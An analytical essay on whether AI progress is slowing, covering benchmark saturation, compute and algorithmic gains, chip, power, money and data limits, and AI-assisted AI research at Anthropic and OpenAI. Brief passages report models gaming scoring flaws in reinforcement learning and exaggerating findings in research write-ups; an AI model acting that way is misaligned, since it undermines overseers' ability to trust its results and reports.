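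Among models without reasoning training, the best score on the public index rose by about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, a trend Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026. Extending that trend to September 2026 gives a score of 165 to 166. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index therefore shows no slowdown up to then.

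Other analyses also find faster growth after 2023. Epoch AI had earlier dated the change on the index to April 2024, seven months before the reports of a wall. It later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. Stanford's annual survey of the field, AI Index 2026, concluded that AI capability is not plateauing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, found the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

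These findings are only partly independent, because many of the benchmarks involve mathematics or programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have used reinforcement learning most heavily. If models improved quickly at such tasks and slowly at everything else, several of the measures would show progress speeding up at the same time. Progress is uneven even within mathematics and programming. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but scored 164 on its index for software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

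The indexes and the loss curves also show different trends in 2026. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss was falling roughly four to ten times as fast as before, according to 机器之心, but found no comparable acceleration in the ECI. A given fall in loss may now bring a smaller gain in ability, or the benchmarks may not measure all of the gain.

Anthropic's index somewhat supports the second possibility. From o3 to Claude Fable 5, the ECI rose by about 15 points and the AECI by about 21. The AECI includes some of Anthropic's own tests, which may distinguish better between strong models. But Anthropic tests its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with publicly available ones, which could exaggerate the AECI's rise. Neither index shows a plateau, but they differ considerably on the pace of progress.

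### How a saturated test can look like a plateau

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. The formula behind the index shows why this looks like a plateau. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a *k* of 0.1, and suppose that each new model is 10 points more capable than the last:

| Capability of the model | Expected score | Gain over the previous model |
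|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | – |
| 140 | 50% | 23 points |
| 150 | 73% | 23 points |
| 160 | 88% | 15 points |
| 170 | 95% | 7 points |
| 180 | 98% | 3 points |

The models improve by the same amount every time, but their scores on this benchmark rise steeply and then flatten. Someone who saw only these scores could easily conclude that AI had nearly stopped improving.

Scores near the maximum are also imprecise. On a benchmark like this one with 100 questions, a model that gets 99 right instead of 98 appears to be 7 points more capable. That is half a year's progress at the current trend, but it depends on one question, which the model may have guessed. An index can reduce this problem by including harder benchmarks, but people have to keep writing them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

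Flawed questions can keep the highest achievable score on a test well below 100%. If a sixth of the tasks reject correct solutions, a model that solves everything honestly will score only 83%. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, then the standard test of programming ability. It had found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems it examined, as Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts. Models that seemed stuck on those problems may have been solving them correctly.

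The same test could also make models look better than they were, because they had evidently been trained on some of its problems and solutions. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the official solution, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its answer when provided with only the task's identification number. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of its tasks were also faulty. By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Leaked answers alone are unlikely to explain such a fast rise, but nobody can say exactly how much of it was real progress.

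Low scores are more informative when a benchmark leaves plenty of room for improvement. In July 2026, Epoch AI launched one such benchmark, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a model improves at a task with repeated attempts. The models struggled to improve. Learning from experience matters in most jobs, but a model that can barely do it could still score highly on tests where it starts afresh with every question.

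## How much of the progress comes from hardware, and could the inputs run out?

Almost everyone accepts that today's models would be impossible without enormous computing power. Critics who describe deep learning as old statistics on faster chips go further and expect progress to fade when the chips stop improving. People disagree about whether better methods also contributed much. Researchers can test this by estimating how much computing power older methods would have needed to match the results of newer ones.

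### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that can use more and more computation prove most effective in the end. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so they try to improve a system by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler system that uses much more of it overtakes theirs. Sutton's examples include chess, where programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat programs built around human strategy. The same thing later happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

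Sutton recommends search and learning because, unlike most methods, they keep improving as computation grows. He doesn't claim that methods are unimportant, though his essay can sound like support for the critics.

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is an example of a design that faster chips made practical. Google researchers introduced it in 2017. The previous leading design for language, the LSTM, read text one word at a time and compressed everything it had read into a running summary of fixed size. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier word in its input, and in training it processes all the words of a passage at once. Graphics chips are well suited to processing words in parallel, so faster chips helped the transformer more than the LSTM.

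### Dividing the credit

Suppose in one year a developer uses 4 times as much computing power to train its new model, and better methods make each operation 3 times as useful. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods on 12 times as much compute as the previous model. Researchers call the product of compute and this efficiency gain effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, we compare them using logarithms. Compute accounts for ln 4 ÷ ln 12, or 56%, of the improvement, and better methods for the other 44%.

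After three years of twelvefold annual growth, effective compute would be 1,728 times as large. If physical compute had stayed fixed while methods improved threefold a year, effective compute would still have grown 27-fold.

The best-known attempt to measure these factors is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling formula that treats better methods as equivalent to extra compute. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months), which is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. But developers increased the compute they used even faster, and the paper attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to compute.

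In a later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues question whether the two factors can be separated so neatly. They started from an estimate, based on Ho and colleagues' work, that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed individual improvements from small models to measure each one's effect. These experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other improvements reported in the literature accounted for a further gain of less than tenfold.

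Most of the missing gain came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a training run of 10^20 operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^25 operations it would be 64 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs. Once they allowed for it, they could account for a gain of about 6,900 times, most of it from the change from LSTMs to transformers. That figure depends on extrapolating from small experiments to much larger models.

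If this is right, better methods have done little for small models, and a developer without much computing power may not notice a method that would work well at scale. A halt in the growth of computing power would then probably slow the improvement in methods too.

Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute for leading models since 2018, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from buying more chips and using them for longer. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives Epoch AI's breakdown: each year, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips, ran them for 1.5 times as long, and had chips that were 1.4 times as fast. Training runs can't keep lengthening at that rate for many more years. A 100-day run that grew by half each year would last a full year after just over three years, and its chips and methods would be out of date by the time it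 finished.

### The training compute behind Claude

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that hardware explains all the progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. These models include some that were among the most capable in the world when they came out, 机器之心 reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

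Leaked data suggest that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip could do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. At a third of that speed, a common rate in practice, the chips would have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, a model from March 2023. That increase is too small to explain the difference in what the models can do.

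McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan goes further, saying algorithmic progress has dominated. He thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run. Ho and colleagues reached a different conclusion partly because they studied an earlier period, when the size of training runs was growing very fast.

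The disclosure covers only "most" models, which may not include the largest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations. A small model can also learn from a larger model's text, and the published figure may not include the compute used to generate it.

Finding better methods takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing power for experiments and other development work, not for the final training of models it released. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it.

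The evidence therefore contradicts the strong version of the critics' claim. But the methods that contributed most need a lot of computing power, either to discover them or to get their full benefit, so a hardware shortage would still matter.

### Chips

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip went on sale and ChatGPT's success set off a rush to buy it. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

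Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than these figures suggest. An agent works with a long record of what it has already read and done, so a chip's memory speed matters as well as its arithmetic speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's research, says this capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6 times. Part of this growth was a one-off. By Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300 chip can serve eight times as many agents as the older H200, but the next chip, Rubin, can serve only about 2.2 times as many as the GB300. In a test with a real model, the GB300 reached about half the capacity Epoch AI had calculated.

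Satariano, Mozur and colleagues estimate in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that, at present rates, the world would have the equivalent of about 200 million of today's AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as in mid-2026. There is no clear date at which chip production must stop growing. The greater danger is an interruption to production, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

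A shortage can also affect the largest training runs before it affects the whole industry. In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 operations until 2027. He also calculated that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. Even a three-year cycle would require nearly fivefold growth each year, about double the current rate for chip sales.

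### Electricity and places to build

AI data centres have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at its peak, according to Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*. Heffernan's *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone has announced deals for 26 gigawatts' worth of chips, although 10 of those gigawatts come from a letter of intent.

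Chips are becoming more efficient, but not fast enough to stop demand for power from rising. Heffernan cites a finding that leading AI supercomputers have increased the computing they do per unit of energy by about 1.34 times a year. If total computing power grows 2.5 times a year, electricity use must grow nearly 1.9 times a year (2.5 ÷ 1.34). In three years, that would raise demand from 29.6 gigawatts to more than 190, around two-fifths of average US electricity use today. Utilities are very unlikely to add that much by 2029, so either efficiency has to improve faster or computing power has to grow more slowly.

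Heffernan, who writes for investors, argues that the main bottleneck has already moved from chips to memory and then to electricity, transformers and grid connections. But builders were still finding ways round these problems in mid-2026. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers can also split a training run between several sites, though this is somewhat less efficient.

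Public opposition may be harder to overcome. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). More than 70% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so similar votes elsewhere in the country could delay a large share of new capacity. Companies could build abroad, but moving projects takes time.

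### Money

Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. All except Microsoft now invest more than their businesses bring in, so they have to borrow or sell shares.

Keeping up the present growth in computing power would require much more spending. Heffernan reports Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. For purchases of computing power to multiply by 2.5 each year, spending must therefore multiply by about 1.7 (2.5 ÷ 1.49). The five companies were investing at an annual rate of $920 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If that grew 1.7-fold each year, it would pass $1.5 trillion by the third quarter of 2027 and reach about $4.4 trillion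 by late 2029, around 14% of the current American economy. Not all of their investment goes on AI, but the conclusion would be similar if only two-thirds did. Growth at this rate can't last much beyond 2028 unless AI brings in far more money than it does now.

Understanding AI reports that by October 2026 companies across the industry were earning revenue from AI at a rate of $345 billion a year, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. Anthropic's annual rate had risen from $9 billion to $81 billion since the start of the year. One analysis found that Anthropic's revenue would need to grow by only about 2% a month, or 27% a year, until 2030 to cover its costs.

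There are also signs of financial strain. Among 85,000 businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's products has hardly grown since July 2026, and the share paying for OpenAI's has been flat since mid-2025. OpenAI raised $11 billion in its latest funding round after hoping for $30 billion. Existing customers are spending much more, so revenue can grow without many new customers, but this makes the industry more dependent on the customers it already has.

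The cost of any single training run is a much smaller problem. An H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a smaller model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). Most of the money goes on experiments and on running models for customers.

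### Text

In 2022 Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. They revised this forecast in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024). After excluding text too poor to be useful and allowing for some repetition, they estimated the stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). If trends at the time continued, the largest models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

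The first deadline has almost passed, and pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic is still falling. The second forecast assumed that training runs would keep growing at their historical pace, which now looks doubtful given Anthropic's figures. We can update it using the rule that training takes about 6 operations per weight per token. If a model trains on *k* tokens for each weight, a run of *C* operations uses √(*kC*/6) tokens. The Chinchilla ratio is *k* = 20. Many modern models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these Nesov has assumed a ratio as high as 120.

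| Training compute (operations) | Text needed at 20 tokens per weight | Text needed at 120 tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 trillion tokens | 45 trillion tokens |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 71 trillion tokens | 173 trillion tokens |
| 10^28 | 183 trillion tokens | 447 trillion tokens |

The first row is an upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models, which at these ratios would have needed at most 6–15% of the estimated stock. The second row is Nesov's guess for the large model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. If the largest runs grew 2.5-fold each year after that, they would need 300 trillion tokens in about 2028 at the higher ratio and about 2030 at the lower one. These dates rest on a guess about one model and an uncertain estimate of the stock, but they suggest text has not run out yet.

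A developer that wants only the best writing could run short long before it has used the whole internet. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a collection of 15 trillion tokens from the web, of which 1.3 trillion came from pages that a classifier rated as educational.

One remedy is to use the best text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as fresh text. After that, each pass was worth less. According to their formula, *U* tokens repeated *R* times after the first pass are worth

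*U* × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4)))

fresh tokens. Four passes through a trillion tokens are worth 3.7 trillion new ones, and 40 passes are worth about 15 trillion. However many times the model reads them, they can never be worth more than 16.4 trillion.

### Artificial data and model collapse

Developers can also use models to write new training text, known as synthetic data. For example, a model might rewrite a messy web page as a clear explanation or produce thousands of variations on a maths problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that synthetic data still can't replace real data in pretraining, but a mixture can work well. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained models on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, these models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than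 models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text.

Reinforcement learning provides another kind of new data. A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a task, the tools to attempt it and a way to score the result. For example, a model might have to fix a broken program so that it passes a set of tests. The model produces its own attempts, so the supply doesn't depend on how much people have written. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments, according to 机器之心. But people or other models have to build them, and a flaw in the scoring can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task. Each attempt also provides less information than the same amount of text would in pretraining, where a model learns something from every token. A pass or fail at the end of a 10,000-token attempt gives it at most one bit.

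Training models on the output of other models can cause model collapse, in which errors build up and rare material disappears. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease. If a model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning the disease, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them does. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents would never learn that the disease exists, and neither would any model trained only on its output.

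Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

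Collapse is not inevitable. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using model-generated data in each round of training, either replacing the old data or adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error after *n* rounds of replacement is *n* times the original error, so it grows without limit. If the old data are kept, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same difference. Developers are closer to the second case because they still have the text people wrote before chatbots existed.

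Keeping the real data isn't always enough. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues proved, also for simple models, that if as little as 1% of the training data is poor synthetic data, using a larger dataset with the same mixture can fail to improve the model. Random errors cancel out as a dataset grows, but if a fixed share of the data is wrong in the same way, adding more of the mixture doesn't remove the error.

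*Beyond Model Collapse* found that a checker can prevent collapse by selecting the better examples, even if the checker itself makes mistakes. A program that passes its tests is useful training material whether a person or an AI wrote it. An AI-written account of a little-known war is riskier, because you can't tell from the text alone whether it is true. Synthetic data can therefore extend the supply of training data much further for programming and mathematics than for history or medicine.

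### Which input would slow progress first?

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a report every five years, is more pessimistic about scaling. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired its 12-member 2026 panel, which also included the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Constantin reports that the panel concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel also judged that AI "is not yet paying its way".

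The panel is right about the finances so far. AI revenue is $345 billion a year, less than two-fifths of what five companies alone are investing, though chips and buildings last for several years and revenue is growing faster than investment. The panel's point about data holds for the best human writing, but the effect on progress has been small. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves after the report came out, and both sets of curves show pretraining improving in 2026 despite any shortage.

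The panel did not forecast a plateau either. It expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, which fits what Anthropic has since disclosed about Claude. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) ends its list of the panel's conclusions with the possibility that the next five years will surprise us as much as the past five if the current pace continues.

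Money is the input most likely to slow progress first, probably between 2027 and 2029. Four of the five largest spenders already depend on investors, who can change their minds within months. Electricity could become the tighter limit at about the same time, especially if local opposition spreads. Text is likely to become a limit later, and developers have better substitutes for it.

If spending on chips stayed flat, computing power would still grow because chips get cheaper. Each year's purchases would provide 1.49 times as much computing power as the previous year's. If electricity use stayed flat, companies could still increase their computing power about 1.34 times a year by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The table assumes that methods now improve threefold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. It shows what happens if they continue at that rate or slow down in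 proportion to compute. Pace is the number of doublings of effective compute per year, relative to now.

| | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency of methods | Growth in effective compute | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 100% |
| Flat spending, methods unaffected | 1.49 times | 3 times | 4.5 times | 75% |
| Flat spending, methods slow too | 1.49 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 44% |
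| Flat electricity use, methods unaffected | 1.34 times | 3 times | 4.0 times | 69% |
| Flat electricity use, methods slow too | 1.34 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 32% |

Gundlach and colleagues' results make the cases in the table where progress in methods also slows more plausible. AI systems that find better methods themselves could make those cases less plausible. Even in the worst of these cases, effective compute would nearly double every year, so a shortage of money or power would probably cause a marked slowdown rather than a lasting plateau.

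## Could AI that does AI research keep progress going?

If money or electricity runs short, developers could still make progress by finding better methods, and AI systems now do part of that research. A better model speeds up research, so the developer can build the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research further. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), although many people reserve the term for an AI system that designs its own successor without human help. No developer has announced such a system, but a weaker loop, in which people and AI work together, already exists. How much progress it can produce depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

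### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Suppose each doubling of AI capability also doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling takes 12 months. Research then goes twice as fast, but the next doubling takes more work because developers have already used the easiest improvements. The table shows how long the doublings take if the work grows by a factor of 1.5, 2 or 3 each time.

| | Work grows 1.5 times | Work grows 2 times | Work grows 3 times |
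|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third doubling | 6.75 months | 12 months | 27 months |

Each time equals the previous one multiplied by the growth in work and divided by the growth in research speed. For example, if the work grows by a factor of 1.5 and research speed doubles, a time of 12 is followed by one of 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9. Progress accelerates if research speed grows faster than the work, and slows if the work grows faster.

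We shouldn't extend these sequences too far. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months, so something else, such as the time it takes to train a model, would have to limit the pace. If the work triples each time, the tenth doubling would take 38 years, which is a plateau in practice. But the example assumes AI is the only input that grows. Developers also hire people and buy chips, so progress can continue even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

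*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how quickly research gets harder in other fields. It calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. There were about twenty doublings in between, so each needed about 15% more researchers than the last. For the productivity of the whole American economy, the paper's estimates imply that each doubling takes eight or nine times as much research as the last. Although the research needed to double the number of transistors grew slowly, chips didn't improve explosively, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't double the number of chip designers. An equivalent improvement in AI might come closer to doubling the number of researchers in its own field.

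The example also treats research as if it needed only thinking. In practice researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in methods ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the total labour done by people and AI, but research compute (the chips that run experiments) stays the same, research goes only 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, successive doublings would then take 12, 12.3 and 12.6 months, instead of the 12, 9 and 6.75 months they would take if research speed doubled each time. A shortage of chips for experiments can therefore keep progress roughly steady when it would otherwise accelerate.

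### An outside look at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

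METR found that Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a looser judgement that allows for doubts about the index, METR's staff said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's own earlier estimate was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't yet use. Released models alone provide less evidence of a lasting acceleration.

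The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. AI assistance may have contributed little to the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that human research, not AI assistance, produced the gains the company could identify in Mythos Preview.

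METR acknowledges another possible problem: Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's scores on the same index give this some support. In dprkay's graphs, Anthropic's score has recently risen by 29 points a year, so its earlier rate was about 15. OpenAI's score rose from 127 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 149 with o3 in April 2025, a rate of 24 points a year. Anthropic's recent rate is only about 1.2 times that. However, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in that period, so its pace may have been unusually fast.

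The index consists largely of well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress on messier work may have accelerated less. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it studied. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test, but Epoch AI also had little data from before reasoning models, which made a change harder to detect.

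### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before.

Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would show other developers how to speed up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but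 it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

We can at least work out how much AI would have to help to double the pace of progress. The previous section used rough figures in which compute grows 2.5 times and methods become three times as efficient each year, which together multiply effective compute by 7.5. Doubling that pace means multiplying effective compute by about 56 (7.5²) each year. If compute still grows 2.5 times a year, methods would have to become 22.5 times as efficient each year, so their efficiency would have to double 2.8 times as often as it does now.

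Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a similar speed-up, of 2 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She guesses that it now has to make researchers about ten times as productive.

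In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model gave a similar estimate, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regards this as very weak evidence, because people put little thought into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. Workers can also be wrong about whether AI helps at all. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but the same bias could still inflate the staff's estimates.

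The evidence that Anthropic's staff produce more code is firmer. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026). His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

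Cotra's tenfold figure also assumes that research compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become much more productive would buy more chips to test their ideas. If labour and research compute both rose to 2.8 times their previous trends, methods would improve 2.8 times as fast without a tenfold gain in labour. By Greenblatt's formula, labour would account for 55% of that improvement and compute for 45%. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

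METR's finding concerned the compute used in training, while Tadepalli is writing about experiments, so the finding doesn't refute this argument. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano make a broader form of it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports their finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. AI may have caused some of the extra spending by making experiments more worthwhile, but that part of the acceleration would still end if investors stopped paying for more chips.

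OpenAI's account of its own progress is closer to the economists' view. The company credits the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 more to its investment in research and computing than to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

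Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to it, and AI is plausibly the cause. The week METR's report came out, the company said in a stock market filing that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra thought METR's report showed that the company had already met it.

### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives much more detail than Anthropic has about the work that AI does. The company estimated how often its coding agents finished research tasks on their own:

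| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

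These success rates have risen quickly but are still too low for agents to run a long project alone. If a project has five tasks in a row and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each, it will complete all five about 2% of the time (0.46^5). A person who checks each result and corrects mistakes can greatly raise the odds. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished often needs substantial correction, and that agents are weak at planning experiments and judging research.

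People also still decide what to work on. OpenAI had earlier classified its agents' activity across six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents were doing more in every phase but still rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI described the system as an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks lasting several days under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

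Agents can take on quite large pieces of work when the goal is clear. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose instruction.

In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at public prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its labour, six people with agents would then produce as much as ten without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. The two groups used different models and answered different questions, but OpenAI's researchers may have been more careful because their question involved giving something up.

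### Can agents find new methods?

Much of the work in these reports is engineering. To drive progress without people, AI would also have to find better ways to train models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models also exaggerated their findings in their write-ups, which is a serious fault in a system meant to build on its own results.

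Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the problem. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

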